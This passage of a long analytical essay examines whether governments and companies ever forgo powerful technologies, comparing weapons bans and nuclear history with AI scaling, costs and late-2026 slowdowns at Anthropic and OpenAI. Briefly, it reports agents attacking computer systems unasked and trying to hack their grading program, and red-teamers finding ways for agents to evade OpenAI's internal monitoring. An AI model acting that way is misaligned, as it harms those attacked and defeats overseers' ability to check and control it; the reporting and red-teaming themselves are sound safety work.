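Harrison, who has taken part in AI protests, acknowledges that the ranges are personal judgments made after two to four hours of research on each case, and asks experts to point out mistakes. The original definition subtracted the chance of the outcome without protest from 100 percent, which wrongly assumed that protest had made the outcome certain. If protest had raised the chance from 40 to 60 percent, that formula would have credited it with 60 percentage points instead of 20. Harrison changed the definition after a reader, Jobst Heitzig, pointed out the error.

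Harrison's selection of cases is a harder problem to fix. The study covers movements that might have succeeded but no comparable set that failed. It also leaves out the American supersonic airliner and Project Plowshare, partly because other causes seemed more important. Excluding cases where other causes mattered more makes protest look more effective on average. But Harrison probably reached the wrong conclusion about the airliner after a few hours of research, since the votes in Congress suggest that the plane would have survived without the campaign against it.

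Even if the ranges are right, they are less encouraging for protesters than the headline suggests. The estimates for protest are highest for a climate target, a university experiment and a crop. No estimate exceeds 15 points in the cases where governments gave up nuclear weapons or signed treaties about them.

### What a list leaves out

An invented example shows how such a survey can go wrong. Suppose that over a century governments consider 200 dangerous technologies, 40 of which would be very useful to whoever built them. Governments drop a tenth of those 40 and three-quarters of the other 160. Half of the dropped projects leave no public record.

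| | Less useful | Very useful | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considered | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Went ahead | 40 | 36 | 76 |
| Dropped | 120 | 4 | 124 |
| Dropped and on record | 60 | 2 | 62 |

A researcher who searches for abandoned technologies finds 62. Maas is right that such a list is too short, because it omits another 62 that have vanished. A researcher who compares the 62 on the list with the 76 that went ahead would conclude that governments hold back 45 percent of the time, when the true figure is 62 percent. But someone predicting what will happen to a very useful technology needs the second column, where governments held back in only 4 of 40 cases, or 10 percent. The researcher's estimate is more than four times that rate, even though it leaves out half the abandoned projects.

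The researcher must then decide which of the 62 were very useful. Suppose the researcher recognises the two that were, but also mistakes a tenth of the other 60 for very useful. Six of the eight apparent refusals of a very useful technology would then be errors. The researcher could also make the opposite mistake, by assuming that a technology was useless because nobody built it.

Most surveys don't count the projects that went ahead, so they can't show how often governments refuse very useful technologies. Four refusals would be one in ten if governments had built 36 such technologies, but about one in 900 if they had built 3,600. The same 62 cases would turn up either way.

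Nuclear weapons programmes are a partial exception, because historians can list nearly all of them. Maas counts 31 to 38 programmes that countries undertook or considered, and only nine countries have the weapons today. This is better evidence than a list of abandoned projects alone, though the total includes countries that did little more than discuss the idea.

Newer lists have the same problem. In an UnHerd article, Morrison (2025) includes eugenics, thalidomide and asbestos among "banished" technologies. People turned against thalidomide and asbestos after they had done great harm, and doctors have since brought thalidomide back to treat cancer. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the more modest claim that humanity can clearly impede technology, since the United States has done so with nuclear power, new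 drugs and housing. A few examples are enough to prove this because the claim is not about how often people succeed.

### Surveys that start from bans

A survey can also be biased towards bans that failed. The Technium's *The Futility of Prohibition*, by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, found about 40 large-scale bans on technologies in the past thousand years and concluded that few last and that bans are getting shorter. But Kelly's chart includes only bans that have ended. A ban imposed ten years before the count can appear only if it lasted less than ten years, while one from 1600 could have lasted for centuries. Newer bans would therefore look shorter even if bans were lasting as long as they used to.

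Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, uses a better method, comparing successful and failed attempts to regulate weapons. States have mostly refused to restrict weapons that work well or threaten the existing military order, such as submarines and nuclear weapons. They have been more willing to ban weapons that cause wounds army doctors cannot easily treat, such as those whose fragments do not show up on X-rays. Landmines are a partial exception to the pattern for effective weapons, because armies used them widely but a long campaign turned opinion against them. The United States, Russia and China, which had invested heavily in landmines, have still resisted a ban.

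The date of a survey can also change its result. In 1899 states agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. A survey in 1903 would have counted this as a success, but France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not ratify the 1907 renewal, which did little to restrict bombing in later wars. Watts has the advantage of writing much later.

### Has anyone given up a decisive advantage?

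Sceptics think the surveys miss the main point, that nobody has ever given up a decisive advantage without a substitute for it. The historian Bret Devereaux makes a strong case for a version of this in ACOUP's *Collections* (2020), an essay on why modern armies no longer use chemical weapons. He concludes that gas does less than the same weight of high explosive. A gas mask and protective suit cost about $500, less than a soldier's rifle, while nothing a soldier can wear will stop a one-ton bomb. Gas also hinders an army that relies on moving fast.

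Devereaux's best evidence is that several of the powers that refuse to sign bans on landmines and cluster munitions have been destroying their chemical weapons. A general willingness to give up cruel weapons therefore does not explain their behaviour. The armies of Iraq and Syria, which could not fight in the modern way, did use gas. He concludes that "the only way you ban weapons is after they are basically useless anyway".

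An article in War on the Rocks objects that chemical and biological agents proved useful against insurgents in Rhodesia and Syria. Devereaux's argument already allows for this, because weak forces have worse alternatives than strong ones do. A reader of his essay made the better objection that no government would bother to sign a treaty against toy foam guns, so uselessness alone cannot explain why a ban exists. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, likewise argue that states weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems. Moral pressure can therefore matter, but mostly where the military value is low.

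The strongest proposed counterexamples involve nuclear weapons. Kazakhstan inherited a large arsenal in 1991, and its president suggested the next year that it might stay a nuclear state for a time, partly out of fear of Russia. It gave the weapons up by 1995, but it received American money and technical help, and it probably could not soon have used missiles that Moscow had controlled. Sweden could have built a bomb by the late 1950s and formally dropped the idea in 1968. Its leaders had come to think that a small arsenal would deter little and might draw the country into a war, so they did not see it as a decisive advantage.

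The American monopoly on the atomic bomb after 1945 was a much clearer advantage. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the lessons researchers have drawn from that period, describes how new technologies can briefly make radical proposals politically possible. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States offered to put atomic weapons under international control. The plan failed, and the United States kept the bomb. One study in the review argues that rivals cannot be expected to accept a proposal that locks in one country's lead.

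Technologies other than weapons can involve large sums of money, but they rarely offer a decisive advantage. Germany closed its last nuclear plants in 2023 despite high energy prices, but it had other sources of electricity. Ordinary trials produced Covid vaccines, though later than challenge trials would have. Geoengineering might be worth at least a hundred times what it costs, but the benefits would reach every country, including rivals of the country that paid for it.

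Japan's restrictions on guns under the Tokugawa shoguns look like a more promising example, because firearms plainly won battles, but the shoguns had already won Japan's civil wars and were disarming their own subjects. Maas says the ban lasted 250 years and Kelly says a century, which shows how little anyone checks such lists. Suleyman adds that Japan eventually had to adopt foreign technology.

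None of these cases refutes the sceptics. The 1922 naval treaty comes closest, but under it the United States gave up its chance to outbuild Japan in return for limits on Japan's fleet, and the sceptics' rule allows such an exchange.

The rule that countries never give up a decisive weapon without a substitute is also weaker than it sounds. Whenever a country gives up a weapon, the rule's defenders can say that the weapon was not decisive or that the country had a substitute, so no case could ever count against the rule. Decisive advantages are rare, too, so even an unbroken record would be limited evidence. Suppose there have been only five and countries kept them all. If the chance of giving one up were 45 percent, countries would still keep all five about one time in twenty. The Hoover Institution makes the more careful claim that efforts to ban a technology "usually collapse" once it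 becomes central to military power.

AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, reviews 80 years of arms control. It first compares military AI with biological weapons and finds the comparison discouraging. Autonomous weapons, like biological agents, depend on civilian technology that can be turned to military use, and the major powers that blocked inspections for the biological weapons treaty in 2001 now resist binding rules on autonomous weapons. But the treaty is again one case, chosen because of how it turned out.

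A fairer test would start with a list of every project a government considered in a given year, record how useful officials expected each to be, and only then check what happened to it. Secrecy around weapons makes such a list hard to compile, and none of these surveys has one.

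## Do larger AI models run out of uses as larger bombs did?

Militaries gave up the largest bombs mainly because smaller, more accurate ones could do the same job. Frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time, has improved partly through scaling, which means using more computation, more data and larger models. If larger models ran out of uses, companies might stop building them without any law or treaty. How likely that is depends on what larger models can do that smaller ones cannot, and on whether anything else could do it more cheaply.

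### How much a larger model improves

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. Researchers measure its mistakes by the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14 percent.

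Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They found that the loss *L* fell smoothly as training compute *C*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, went up:

$$L = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

where *C<sub>c</sub>* is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10 to the power −0.05, or about 0.89, which is a cut of 11 percent. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. The pattern held while compute grew a hundred-million-fold, provided that the researchers split it well between a larger model and more data.

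That exponent is now mainly of historical interest, since developers have changed their data and methods. A more recent treatment, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), still describes the exponent as small in many experiments, but calls the law a local description of the data and not a universal theorem. It also adds a floor that the loss can never go below:

$$L = L_\infty + \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

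The floor *L*<sub>∞</sub> exists because nobody can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues guessed that it was around 1.7 for the text they used. If so, a model whose loss fell by 11 percent, from 2.0 to 1.78, would have removed almost three-quarters of the error that any model could remove. They suggested that even a small drop in loss towards the floor might make a large practical difference.

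They also expected their law to fail at or before about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, give or take a factor of ten. Developers have since gone well past that. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each main version of OpenAI's GPT models up to GPT-4 was about a hundred times larger than the last, and a GPT-5 on the same trend would have needed 10<sup>27</sup> operations, which implies roughly 10<sup>25</sup> for GPT-4.

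### What a small fall in error is worth

A lower loss is useful only for what it lets a model do, so the exponent alone isn't enough to determine whether a larger model is worth having. Similarly, a bomb's yield alone doesn't determine its usefulness, because the size of the target city limits what a larger explosion is worth.

Some uses of AI have a limit of this kind. If a model corrects spelling perfectly, a customer who wants only that has no reason to pay for a larger one. But reducing errors can also make new uses possible. Suppose a model gets each step of a job right 99 percent of the time, and a single mistake ruins the job. It will finish a 100-step job 37 percent of the time. If its error rate falls by 11 percent, it will finish 41 percent of the time, an improvement few customers would notice. If its error rate falls by nine-tenths, it will finish 90 percent of the time, and the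 customer can hand over work that previously needed a person. Halving the error rate doubles the length of the job that the model can finish half the time.

The scaling law predicts a model's loss on ordinary text, not its chance of making a mistake at work, so nobody can use it to tell when a new use will appear. Kaplan and colleagues speculated in 2020 that smooth improvement in the loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability", and they called for research on whether a lower loss led to better performance on useful tasks.

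In a table of differences between AI and nuclear weapons in *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) write that only AI "has advantages that don't plateau". They don't argue for this claim, and it is too strong for any single use of AI. It is more plausible for AI as a whole, because people have many kinds of work to give it, while a giant bomb was useful for little except destroying cities and bunkers.

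### Two oversized models

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, trained with about ten times as much compute as GPT-4. No single cluster of machines was large enough, so the company trained it across several. *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes, compares the model's price with the launch price of GPT-4o, a smaller model. GPT-4.1, in the last row below, came out two months after GPT-4.5.

| Model | Per million tokens read | Per million tokens written |
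|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | $75 | $150 |
| GPT-4o | $5 | $15 |
| GPT-4.1 | $2 | $8 |

When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5, it warned that the model took so much computing to run that it might not stay in the API, which other companies use to build AI into their own products. In April, OpenAI told developers it would remove the model from the API in July because GPT-4.1 did as well or better on many tasks for much less money.

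Competition probably mattered too. Josh You, an analyst at the research group Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from its rival Anthropic, and that this was "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view. This is an outsider's opinion, but it fits OpenAI's later choices.

Scaling does not seem to have failed with GPT-4.5. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* tests this using eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months in 2024, the largest about 400 times the size of the smallest. Because the releases were so close together, differences between the models should come mostly from scale. Extrapolating their scores to larger scales gives a forecast of how much GPT-4.5 should have improved on GPT-4, and GPT-4.5 met or beat that forecast. One company's models are a weak basis for a forecast about another's,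 but the result suggests that OpenAI got roughly the improvement it paid for, then found that other methods would have given it more for the money.

Meta's largest model had a worse record. In April 2025 the company announced Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training, and released two smaller models, Scout and Maverick. It had used Behemoth to help train Maverick. The next month, newspapers reported that Meta had delayed Behemoth's release because its engineers were struggling to improve it enough. The company never released it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that Behemoth used more than three times as much training compute as GPT-4 without clearly beating competitors' best models.

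### A cheaper way to the same ability

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was very probably trained with less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributes this to better use of post-training. A model first learns to predict text, which is called pre-training, and developers then post-train it on more specific tasks, such as solving problems step by step. Until 2024, most developers used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then they found ways to improve models much more through post-training, and could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute.

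In Epoch's example, a company that had been spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get equally good results by cutting pre-training to $20 million and keeping post-training at $2 million. The figures are rough, and the saving varies between tests. OpenAI could in principle have used the new methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time, data and experiments than it could manage while competitors were gaining on it.

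Better post-training let a smaller model outperform a larger one, much as better guidance let a missile destroy a silo with less than a hundredth of the Tsar Bomba's yield. Meta's decision not to release Behemoth was restraint in the broad sense, since the company could have released it. But neither Meta nor OpenAI gave up an ability it wanted, because they had found, or hoped to find, a cheaper way to get it.

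Better aim meant that designers could reduce a warhead's yield, because a larger warhead adds nothing to a missile that is already almost certain to destroy its target silo. Better post-training does not make larger AI models redundant in the same way, because a developer can apply it to a larger model and get a better result than either change would give alone. Epoch projected that OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though the final training run for GPT-5 was smaller.

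Post-training could also be expanded with little extra compute only while it was a small part of the total. Epoch cites an estimate that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, if it started at a hundredth of pre-training compute, it would match it in eight months, and every further increase would take a lot more compute. Epoch therefore expected the drop in training compute to be temporary and GPT-6 to be trained with more compute than GPT-4.5.

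Companies now publish so little about training that this is difficult to check. An outside guess is that Mythos, the larger type of model that Anthropic introduced in 2026, took about 10<sup>27</sup> operations to train. That is the size OpenAI skipped with GPT-5, and roughly what the long-run trend would predict for a model of that date. The guess is based on Anthropic's overall supply of computing and could easily be wrong by a large factor. If it is even roughly right, companies moved away from very large models for about a year, whereas the 50-megaton bomb has not come back in sixty years.

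### Returns in late 2026

The cost of reaching a given level of AI ability is falling quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on each of five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

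The cost fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics but 7- to 10-fold for games. The decline was fastest just after a model first reached a given score, at about 75-fold a year, and slowed to less than fivefold a year two years later. This is probably because the first company to offer an ability can charge extra until rivals catch up.

These figures describe the cost of repeating what models could already do, so they don't measure the return on making a model larger. They do explain why GPT-4.5 was vulnerable, because a company that relies on size alone for its lead may have only a few months to earn the money back. The figures may also overstate the fall in cost. Nils Lehr, a reader of the article, objected that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so part of the fall in price may be a subsidy. Another reader pointed out that a business also pays for retries, checking and the person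 who approves the result, and expected those costs to fall much more slowly.

The best evidence about the newest models comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI. Its researchers studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, examining internal test results and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup. They tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80 percent of it.

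If that is right, AI can be used to help make its successor, which no bomb could. But the estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and it drops to 1.4 when the researchers include other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence its researchers had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Readers outside the two organisations therefore cannot check much of the argument.

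In September 2026, OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* post (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The November sequel, *Research acceleration* (2026), measured how well AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, did the work that OpenAI's researchers gave them. The agents completed an estimated 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

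Results vary widely around the average. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved watching over training runs, but failed at 75 percent of those that involved complex code for running models. At OpenAI's list prices, which the company does not pay itself, the heaviest users among the researchers ran up bills of as much as $23,000 a day. Computing is scarce there, so managers would probably not let staff use so much of it on agents that were no help. OpenAI cautions that research as a whole is likely to speed up less than these measures do.

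Both companies have a commercial interest in looking as though their research is accelerating, and both sets of figures lean towards tasks with clear answers. Results on ordinary office work are less impressive. Epoch AI gave six models, including the leading ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, real tasks from its own work, and *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard it expects of an employee. A better model would therefore have uses that these models don't.

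### What the computing costs

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending in those three months was close to the 1993 estimate of the Superconducting Super Collider's total cost, without adjusting for inflation. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

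Much of that computing runs finished models rather than training new ones. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The American arsenal also shifted towards smaller and more numerous weapons after 1960, but its total megatonnage fell, whereas total computing capacity has not.

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical data centre drawing one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run. If the owner writes off the upfront cost over five years, the total is about $8.5 billion a year, of which running costs are about a tenth. Shutting down a finished centre would therefore save very little, and the owner would do better to cut prices and keep it busy. If AI began to run short of uses, existing data centres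 would probably keep running for years, and orders for new ones would fall first.

A cancelled data centre is therefore good evidence of lack of use only if its owner dropped it because no customer would rent it. In early 2025 Microsoft gave up some leases and paused a $1 billion project in Ohio. Some analysts took this as a sign of weak demand, but the company still planned to spend about $80 billion on data centres that financial year. Data Center Watch, a project that follows local campaigns, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Those delays are not evidence of weak demand. Builders may also have to wait for power or equipment.

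In November 2026, Epoch still described demand for AI chips as greater than supply. This suggests there is no general shortage of uses for AI, although companies may be buying chips to serve customers they will never get.

### Slow spread and saturation

Many useful technologies take decades to change how people work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on people and organisations than on the models' abilities. In their example, AI may find promising drugs faster, but companies still have to spend years testing them on patients. The argument builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

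They also see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. When they had leading agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. If models keep improving only on tasks a computer can grade, new uses could run out well before test scores stop rising.

This argument about speed is serious, but it gives little support to the idea that companies will lose interest in larger models. Electricity also spread slowly, and people kept building power stations. Kapoor and colleagues themselves expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they plan to repeat their research test with newer agents.

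Slow adoption could still make scaling too expensive to continue. On the five-year assumption, a finished one-gigawatt data centre loses about $7.6 billion of its value for every year it goes without customers. Investors who expected businesses to adopt AI in two years could not wait ten, even if the businesses eventually adopted it. The result would resemble the end of the Superconducting Super Collider, which Congress stopped funding although physicists still wanted it.

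So far, revenue has kept up. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) estimates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Part of the acceleration came from Anthropic, which was growing about tenfold a year, becoming a larger share of the total than before, while OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold. A few months is also too short a period to establish an annual rate.

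These figures, combined with the fall in prices, are the strongest evidence against saturation. If customers in 2025 had wanted only what models could already do, and its price had fallen 13-fold, they would have had to use about 60 times as much of it for revenue to grow 4.7-fold. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, but a 60-fold rise in old uses seems unlikely. Many customers must therefore have moved to newer and more expensive abilities as they appeared. The military never moved to higher yields in this way, because it found few new targets that needed a 25-megaton bomb when one became available.

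A sceptic can fairly object that much of the new revenue comes from a few kinds of work, especially programming, where a computer can test the result. Demand for AI in programming may reach a limit. Continued growth would then depend on another use, and nobody can show in advance that there will be one.

### Signs that uses are running out

The case of GPT-4.5 shows that withdrawing one large model is weak evidence that larger models have run out of uses. The evidence would be stronger if several companies applied their best post-training to much larger models and found that customers still preferred the smaller ones. GPT-4.5 came too early for this test, and Behemoth was a single failure by a company that was already behind.

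| What lack of use would look like | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Customers stay with old models when better ones come out | Revenue was growing several-fold a year when last estimated, despite collapsing prices |
| Chips stand idle and their rental price falls | Demand for chips exceeds supply |
| Owners drop new data centres for want of tenants | Known delays have mixed causes |
| Researchers at AI companies give less work to agents | Their use is rising fast |
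| Open-ended work stays out of reach for several generations of models | No model tested met Epoch's standard for an employee |

Only the last row now leans towards the sceptics, and it will not mean much until there have been several more generations of models. If a company halted training for safety reasons, that halt would not belong in the table, because the company would be giving up a model it expected to be useful.

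Neither rising nor flat test scores reliably show whether larger models are running out of uses. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. When models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, their scores stop rising even if the models are still improving, and an observer could wrongly conclude that the technology has stopped being useful. It is harder to misread how much more customers pay for the newest model than for one a year old. If that difference shrank to almost nothing while the newest model cost far more to train, AI would be in the same position as the bomb in about 1960.

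## What is slowing frontier AI developers now, and will it hold?

Customers still want better AI models, so developers will slow down only for reasons other than weak demand. Several possible reasons appeared in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic delayed training its next model, and OpenAI proposed limits on how capable AI should become. OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers, a group of nonprofits asked a court to halt frontier development, and candidates in the American midterm elections campaigned on AI. As far as outsiders know, no developer has cancelled a frontier model as a result.

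### Anthropic's six weeks

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, saw little sense in slowing AI down when campaigners called for a pause in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons why he changed his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program grading them. The attack did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

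That essay came out in September. On 30 November, Amodei announced in a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that Anthropic had put off pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed better security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) than it could then provide. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main passage.

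*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend its training delay if necessary. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Anthropic's shares began trading less than two weeks before the announcement, so it must now answer to public shareholders if the delays prove expensive.

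This is a moratorium by one company on one stage of its work. Anthropic's researchers can carry on with most of their other work, as weapons laboratories could during the testing pause of 1958 to 1961. Partly for this reason, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the moratorium to make little difference. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports the group's estimate that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The group expects waiting periods to have a larger effect.

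| Wait before a new model can help with AI research | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as Anthropic is trying | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants in law | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates assume that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress. The wait has a larger effect than the training delay because it recurs with every new model, and researchers have to use the older model until it ends. A delayed training run can at least use what researchers discovered in the meantime. Nobody has seen AI research become fully automated, so the ranking of these estimates is more reliable than the numbers. The estimates also leave out the main purpose of the delay. If Anthropic spends the six weeks making its models much harder to steal, it may have been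 right to wait even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon.

Outsiders cannot tell how much Anthropic gave up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining a batch of models and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. Another thought somebody would expose a fake delay after such a public statement. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators employee-like access, and they could settle the question.

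The delay also has to fit within Anthropic's lead. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead over China, and almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival. But in September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. Even if all the American companies slowed down together, they could not safely delay for two years with a lead of only one year over China. They would also have to slow China, which is one purpose of the chip export controls Amodei supports, or reach an agreement with it.

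Lifland thinks many years are needed, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate with China. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Postponed projects are sometimes abandoned. The Soviet Union put off its 20- to 30-megaton bomb in 1956 and then dropped it because the bomb's sponsor died and a better design made it pointless. Anthropic, however, still wants its model, and the delay has an expected end date, so training will probably start in January or soon afterwards.

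### OpenAI's proposed limits

On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable "superintelligence", AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. The limits would rise over time, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Downes (2026) dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. A rising limit can still slow a company down, but only if someone outside the company can judge its safeguards inadequate.

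OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) recommends for comparing developers. Perplexity is *e<sup>L</sup>*, where *L* is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, meaning the model is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among about seven equally likely ones. Perplexity has kept falling as models improved, while many ordinary tests have become too easy to be useful.

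Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests that companies individually promise not to cross common limits until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. If each company kept its promise only as long as the others did, this would be tacit restraint.

For that to work, each company must be able to tell whether its rivals have crossed the limit. In the 1950s, countries could detect a large nuclear test from thousands of miles away, but no instrument outside a data centre can measure a model's perplexity. A company can also use a model internally for months before releasing it.

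Rivals must also detect secret work before it succeeds. In Coe and Vaynman's formula for when an arms agreement holds, λ is the chance that one period of secret work succeeds. In the earlier example, λ was one in ten, and a rival had to detect unfinished work at least 56 percent of the time for the agreement to hold. Developers can predict the result of pretraining fairly well, so λ for a whole training run might be nine in ten. With the other figures unchanged, the cheater would expect to gain $35 billion and lose at most $5 billion, so even certain detection would not deter cheating. A rival would have to check many times during a run, so that the cheater had only a small chance of finishing between checks.

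Figures that companies publish after training cannot do this, but evaluators working inside the companies might. Amodei calls such evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Coe and Vaynman found that a country proving its compliance to arms inspectors may reveal things its rivals can use. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's perplexity figures would likewise give competitors a clearer picture of its position. Evaluators could reduce this problem by checking a company's figures without passing them on.

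Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures, but he thinks perplexity has serious drawbacks as a limit. It does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A perplexity limit could therefore push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

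A limit on perplexity can allow large gains in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. If these are scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, as seems likely, the difference equals about 16 months of progress at the frontier's usual pace.

Perplexity is also easy to manipulate. Ivanov points out in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would assign zero probability to words that do occur. It could still be extremely capable. A company would need a subtler trick, such as making its model worse at predicting kinds of text its customers never use.

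Ivanov also estimated how much a cap would slow progress, using 19 downloadable models. At a fixed perplexity, the models improved by 6.9 points a year on the Epoch index, while the best downloadable models overall improved by 13.3. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown could be smaller, because companies under a cap would probably put more effort into the later stages of training. Even a modest permanent slowdown would hold back progress far more than a single six-week delay.

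Orbital bombs were a much easier case for tacit restraint, because a country that cheated would have gained little, whereas a company that breaks a perplexity limit may get the best model on the market. Competing companies that agree to hold back may also be breaking competition law, a risk that governments do not face. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. A shared limit might last among a few American companies if each had evaluators inside it. Without the evaluators, the limit would probably fail as soon as one company suspected another of breaking it.

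### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. They dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak says the company objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, although talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

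Outsiders cannot decide between these accounts without seeing the messages. Both could be partly true, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while raising a real concern. The three researchers also wrote that they feared that the way people at the company had talked about the dismissals would discourage open disagreement about safety.

The biologists on Project Chariot lost their posts too, but other scientists could examine the plants and animals they had studied. Much of the evidence about frontier AI, however, is inside the companies. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published later in October, shows what a company can gain by letting outsiders in. Two researchers spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its own agents. They found several ways for an agent to evade it, and that it did not cover reinforcement learning runs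 when the testing began. OpenAI has since said that it monitors all such runs for its most capable models, so the evidence improved a safeguard but did not stop a project.

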